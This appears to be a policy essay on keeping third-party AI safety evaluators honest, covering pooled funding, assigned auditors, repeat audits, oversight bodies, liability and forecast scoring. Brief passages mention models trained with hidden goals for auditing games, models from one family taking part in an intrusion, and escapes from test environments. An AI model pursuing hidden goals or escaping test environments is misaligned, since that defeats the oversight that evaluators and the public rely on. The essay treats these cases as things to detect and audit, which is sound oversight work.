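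OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's plan. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that they got less access than Altman had promised. Because the promise was voluntary, OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as keeping it.

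*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A legal duty to give evaluators access would stop a company from withdrawing it after a harsh report. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

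One objection is that sharing an office with a company's staff every day could encourage capture, even in evaluators who own no shares and take no fees. Capture has affected officials with far more power than METR. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside large banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Beim found that examiners had deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

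Bank examiners' reports are secret, though, while METR publishes its reasoning, so outsiders are more likely to notice if METR becomes too deferential. Using several evaluators also helps if they have different interests. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. It planned to train about 30,000 staff for this work. Accenture gains if businesses trust Claude, which damages its independence in appearance even if its evaluators are scrupulous.

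Evaluators may also need a company's help to do their work. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. The subsidy gave OpenAI some influence over how much METR could investigate, and a related model might overlook the same kinds of misbehavior. Having people or a different company's model repeat part of the analysis would be a useful check.

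Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo wants evaluators to test specific safety claims and report publicly whether those claims hold. This would make it harder for a company to present a limited check as a general endorsement.

The other main objection concerns redaction. The rules Anthropic proposed in June would generally let evaluators publish what they liked, except for confidential information. That exception can be very large, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study showed. The proposal would also have evaluators say whether a company's redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered, much as METR did in that study. Readers would then know when something important was missing, but they would have to trust the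 evaluator about what it was, and the company would still decide some of what was left out.

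## Which mechanisms AI evaluators could adopt

An AI evaluator with five equally valuable clients gains by hiding a problem whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. This follows from the simple 1/n condition, which assumes that an honest report always loses the client and that exposure drives every client away. Without those assumptions, concealment pays when

p < q / k,

where p is the chance of exposure, q is the chance that an honest report loses the client, and k is the number of clients who leave if the concealment comes out. An evaluator has less reason to hide problems if q is low and if p and k are high.

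### Separate payment

Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each, and it would need at least seven to get below 15%. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to pay, but the evaluator could also reduce each developer's share by working for other companies.

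A central pool paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, and AI companies could set up a similar one. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so an assessor would no longer lose much work by annoying a company. If an evaluator with five clients had only a 5% chance of losing a client over an honest report, its threshold would fall from 20% to 1%.

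However, the fund would have its own 1/n problem. If five companies contributed equally and voluntarily, any one of them could take away a fifth of the budget by leaving. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, but it would still have to worry about losing contributors. In 2000 the audit profession blocked its own oversight board's investigation by refusing to pay for it. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would be safer. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend a particular way of paying auditors, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

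Nonprofits that refuse fees can still lose access. Suppose access to each of five companies is worth *a* to a nonprofit, and donations worth *D* would stop if it were caught hiding a problem. If all five companies would also shut it out, concealment pays when

p < a / (5a + D).

If the donations are worth as much as access to all five companies, the threshold is 10%, half that of an evaluator without donors. But companies may not mind a lenient evaluator. If they would keep giving it access, only the donors punish it, and the threshold returns to 20%.

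Donors can have their own interests. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, has received money from the AI Underwriting Company and from current and former employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage says these employees want more accountability. Some may also own shares in those developers.

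A legal right of access would let a nonprofit evaluator publish a harsh report without losing its chance to examine the next model. Pooled payment gives a commercial evaluator similar freedom to criticize.

### Assigned auditors

Pooled payment works less well if companies can still choose who examines them. Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because many firms could take the same fairly standard measurements. AI evaluators are scarcer and more specialized. Brundage and colleagues estimated that nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Apollo concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so they cannot simply replace each other.

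A public body could instead assign only the lead evaluator, which would hire specialists for the rest of the work. The developer could object to a conflict of interest or a security risk, but not to an evaluator's reputation for being strict. Each evaluator would serve for about three years, which would give it time to learn how the developer works, and then another evaluator would take over. An evaluator that moved from one developer to its rival would know secrets valuable to both, so it would need strict confidentiality rules and perhaps separate teams.

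Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, supports competition among verifiers, but accepts in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for more ordinary harms.

### Back-checks

An AI test is in one respect easier to repeat than a smoke reading, because the smoke is gone by the next day, while a company can keep an exact copy of a model for a second evaluator to test months later. The company would also have to keep the instructions and filters used with the model. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the second evaluator should compare failure rates over many runs.

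An evaluator who wants to check a decision to release a model needs records from the time, because nobody can rerun the meeting at which managers made it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticizes the FRONTIER Act on this point, arguing that without such records oversight begins too late. Illinois's law could make the problem worse by letting developers restrict auditors' notes and copies.

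The share of audits that a second team would have to repeat depends on the evaluator's threshold. Suppose a repeat exposes a hidden problem 80% of the time, and nothing else would expose it. To deter an evaluator whose threshold is 20%, the second team would have to repeat at least a quarter of the audits, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If pooled payment had already cut the threshold to 1%, repeating one audit in 80 would be enough in theory. But there may be so few audits that this rate would mean no repeats for several years, so a sensible minimum would be one repeat per evaluator every year.

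### An overseer for the evaluators

Back-checks deter an evaluator only if exposure harms it. AI companies might keep hiring an evaluator known to be lenient, in which case k would be close to zero and concealment would nearly always be profitable. An accreditation body could make the evaluator lose all five clients at once by withdrawing its accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues propose an AI version of the PCAOB to oversee evaluators. It would be a private nonprofit that could pay its staff more than the government does, but a government would approve its standards. It could inspect evaluators, fine them, revoke their accreditation and have a second evaluator repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

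A different proposal, made in July 2026, got more attention. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, called for a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. AI companies would provide most of its funding. They would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and might later have to pass the body's tests before selling a model in the United States. Most of the board would be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the start (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

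FINRA oversees brokers, whereas the PCAOB oversees auditors, so a FINRA for AI would be another evaluator whose work somebody would still have to check. FINRA's own record is not very encouraging. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a consultancy's finding that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in its first year with the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. The consultancy advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it is not a neutral critic. But a former head of enforcement at FINRA also said its fines were too low, and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

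By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would set up a system for accrediting auditors, according to Li Jia, who summarized the report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The companies would then be creating the body that decides who is fit to audit them. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, although the organizers had not yet approached everyone on it.

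The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Cohere competes with them, but its complaint is reasonable. Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*).

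Public oversight has political risks. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House's control. The PCAOB's troubles since 2025 suggest that politicians can threaten even a body outside the government. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove the board members of an AI version of the PCAOB, so that no single government could capture it. This might work, but Congress seems unlikely to let foreign governments help discipline American firms.

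The overseer would also compete with evaluators for staff. If there are 300 specialists, hiring 30 inspectors would take a tenth of them. The overseer should probably start with a few inspectors and a compulsory levy, and bar inspectors from working for an evaluator they recently inspected.

Stock exchanges could require audits without waiting for Congress, as the New York Stock Exchange did in 1932 for companies seeking a listing. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. The New York exchange had leverage because companies badly wanted to list there, whereas a company that dislikes the Long-Term Stock Exchange's rules can list elsewhere.

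### Entry examinations

Midwives could learn basic hygiene from a nurse because people already knew what made births safer, but there is much less settled knowledge to test AI evaluators on. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the checking of AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

Brundage and colleagues want a certification program with several levels and special endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They would recruit graduate students and other academics, who have many of the right skills. Examiners could give candidates a model with hidden faults and a few days to find them. They could change the faults every year, whereas a written exam would soon be out of date.

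Evaluators would also need to agree on what counts as safe enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Auditors could then check every company against the same requirements instead of against its own promises.

Accreditation could shut out useful critics. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed no license to test facial analysis software in 2018. Until then, according to Raji and colleagues, the U.S. government's regular tests of face recognition had failed to measure differences between demographic groups. When the government did measure them, it found error rates for Asian and African American people up to 100 times those for white men. The safest rule would require accreditation to sign an official audit, but not to test a public model and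 publish the results.

### Liability

Boiler insurers inspected carefully because they had to pay for explosions, but an AI evaluator could not pay for a catastrophe. A nonprofit with $20 million can lose only $20 million, whether the damage is $50 million or $5 billion. Brundage and colleagues also worry that the threat of huge lawsuits would lead evaluators to refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where their work is most valuable.

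Limited liability could still be useful if the cap is well above the audit fee. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million for an audit, and $500,000 of extra work would make it five percentage points less likely to carelessly miss a fault that leads to a lawsuit. If damages are capped at the fee, the extra work saves at most $100,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If the cap is ten times the fee, the work could save $1 million on average. The evaluator could buy insurance up to the $20 million cap, provided the policy excluded deliberate lies and left the evaluator to pay part of any claim.

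Courts would need a standard of reasonable care, which the profession has not yet developed. Until then, the law could at least punish evaluators who sign statements they know to be false. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from accounting that results improve when the lead auditor must personally sign the findings.

Insurers might eventually pay for evaluations, as Weil hopes. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers often cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security. Audits could supply some of the missing information, so AI auditing may have to improve before insurers can do much to support it.

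### Anonymous tests and protection for testers

Consumers Union could buy a heater anonymously. An AI evaluator can test a public chatbot in much the same way, but not an unreleased model. Anonymity is also harder to preserve with AI because models may identify a tester from small clues, as Transluce's experiment with user profiles suggests.

Tests from ordinary-looking accounts would be particularly useful for checking whether a company notices misuse, because a company that knows which accounts belong to testers may treat them differently. Evaluators could also use software that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" to check whether the version they tested is still the one customers are getting.

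Such tests may break a company's terms of service, and researchers could lose their accounts or be sued. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for testers who act in good faith. Testers would have to follow rules on disclosure and avoid misusing what they found. Companies could promise much of this protection without a new law.

A criminal might claim to be a tester, so testers could deposit a sealed plan with an independent body before they begin. This would let them prove their purpose later without warning the company. The plan would not excuse anyone who went beyond it.

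Brundage and colleagues also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. A safe harbor should therefore stop companies from punishing honest testers, but leave injured people free to sue whoever was responsible.

### Published corrections

*Consumer Reports* withdrew its car-seat ratings within two weeks, after a government agency showed what was wrong with the tests. An AI evaluator's mistakes are harder to prove when a company has redacted the evidence or replaced the model. Evaluators may also fear that admitting mistakes will make them look worse than rivals who stay silent.

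An evaluator could keep a public list of its conclusions, stating which model version each one covered, what it assumed and when it would expire. Brundage and colleagues note that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies change their systems often. They want certificates to lapse automatically after important changes. Weil similarly proposes that insurers reassess a developer after events such as a major training run. The list should distinguish conclusions that were wrong from those that went out of date.

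Evaluators should also correct companies that exaggerate the evaluators' findings. Raji and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised that it was perfectly accurate across demographic groups by a civil liberties group's test method. The claim did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs. Evaluators' contracts should let them respond publicly to misleading claims about their work without asking permission.

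| Mechanism | What made it work before | Does this hold for AI? | Possible form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate payment | The payer did not need a favorable result | Only if companies cannot withdraw the money | Compulsory levy and a legal right of access |
| Assigned auditors | Many auditors could do the same work | Partly; specialists are scarce | Assigned lead evaluator, replaced after three years |
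| Back-checks | A second person could repeat the reading | Yes for saved models, less so for company decisions | Stored models and records, with some audits repeated |
| Oversight body | It could inspect and punish auditors | Not yet | Small AI version of the PCAOB |
| Entry examinations | There was useful knowledge to teach | Partly; methods change quickly | Practical exam with hidden faults |
| Liability | The checker or insurer could pay for the harm | Not for catastrophes | Capped damages for careless audits |
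| Anonymous testing | The shop did not recognize the buyer | Partly, for public models | Varied accounts and a safe harbor |
| Published corrections | Outsiders could prove the mistake | Sometimes | Public list of dated conclusions |

### What a clean record is worth

An evaluator may point out that none of the models it approved has caused a catastrophe. This says very little about a rare risk. If each release has a chance *r* of causing a disaster, the chance that *n* releases all pass safely is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

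(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 10 releases without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of disaster per release is 26%. After 300, it is 1%. The true risk may be far lower than either figure, but evaluators cannot establish that from the record alone. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases without a disaster, or 600 years at 50 releases a year.

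Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every release has the same independent chance of disaster. Suppose an evaluator has approved 300 models, but the first 290 were too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their owners did. Only the last ten provide much evidence about dangerous models, so the relevant limit is 26%. If the next model is much more capable than those ten, even that figure may not apply to it.

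### Building a record sooner

Evaluators make many judgments about events more common than disasters, and they could express these as forecasts. In June, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 "probably" could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Nobody can score that judgment, because "probably" doesn't specify a probability. An evaluator could instead give, for example, a 20% chance that outsiders will publish a way around a particular model's bioweapon filters within three months.

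A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose eight out of ten events happen. An evaluator who gave each one an 80% chance scores 0.16. One who said 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who said 99% scores about 0.20. The score therefore punishes both vagueness and overconfidence.

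Evaluators should all answer the same forecasting questions, chosen by somebody else so that evaluators can't improve their scores by picking easy ones. If a forecast contains sensitive information, the evaluator could file it with the oversight body and publish it later. Someone who forecasts ordinary events well may still be wrong about catastrophes, but repeated failure on the easier questions would be a good reason to doubt their forecasts about catastrophes.

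Planted faults would test evaluators more directly. The oversight body could arrange for a company to train a model with a hidden unwanted behavior, switch off a filter in one of its internal tools, or remove some entries from a list of incidents. The evaluator would know that such tests happen, but not when. The share of planted faults it finds estimates the first half of audit quality as DeAngelo defines it, the chance of discovering a fault. Whether it reports an embarrassing fault is evidence about the second half, the chance of reporting what it discovers.

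Anthropic researchers tried something like this in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result supports evaluators' requests for better access.

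Twenty planted faults would be more informative than 20 clean releases. If an evaluator finds all 20, the 95% upper limit on its chance of missing such a fault is 14% by the same formula. If it finds 16, its success rate is probably between 56% and 94%. These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones, and the people who plant them may not imagine what a model that is actually deceptive would do. They must also keep the faulty models away from customers and keep the list of faults secret from evaluators, who could otherwise use it to cheat, as KPMG did with stolen inspection plans.

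Evaluators can also learn from near misses. American pilots have sent confidential reports of dangerous mistakes to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies could report failed safeguards and escapes from test environments to a similar body, which would remove confidential details and share the lessons. The planned industry standards body would set rules for reporting safety incidents, and those rules could cover near misses.

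Suppose one release in 1,000 causes a disaster and near misses are 100 times as common. After 50 releases, there is a 95% chance that no disaster has happened, but evaluators should have about five near misses to study. The number of near misses is a poor measure of an evaluator's work, because the ratio of near misses to disasters may change as models improve, and a rise in reports may only mean that companies have become more honest. A better measure is how often the evaluator had warned about the weakness behind a near miss. An evaluator that warned about everything would score well on that measure, so somebody would have to count its false alarms too.
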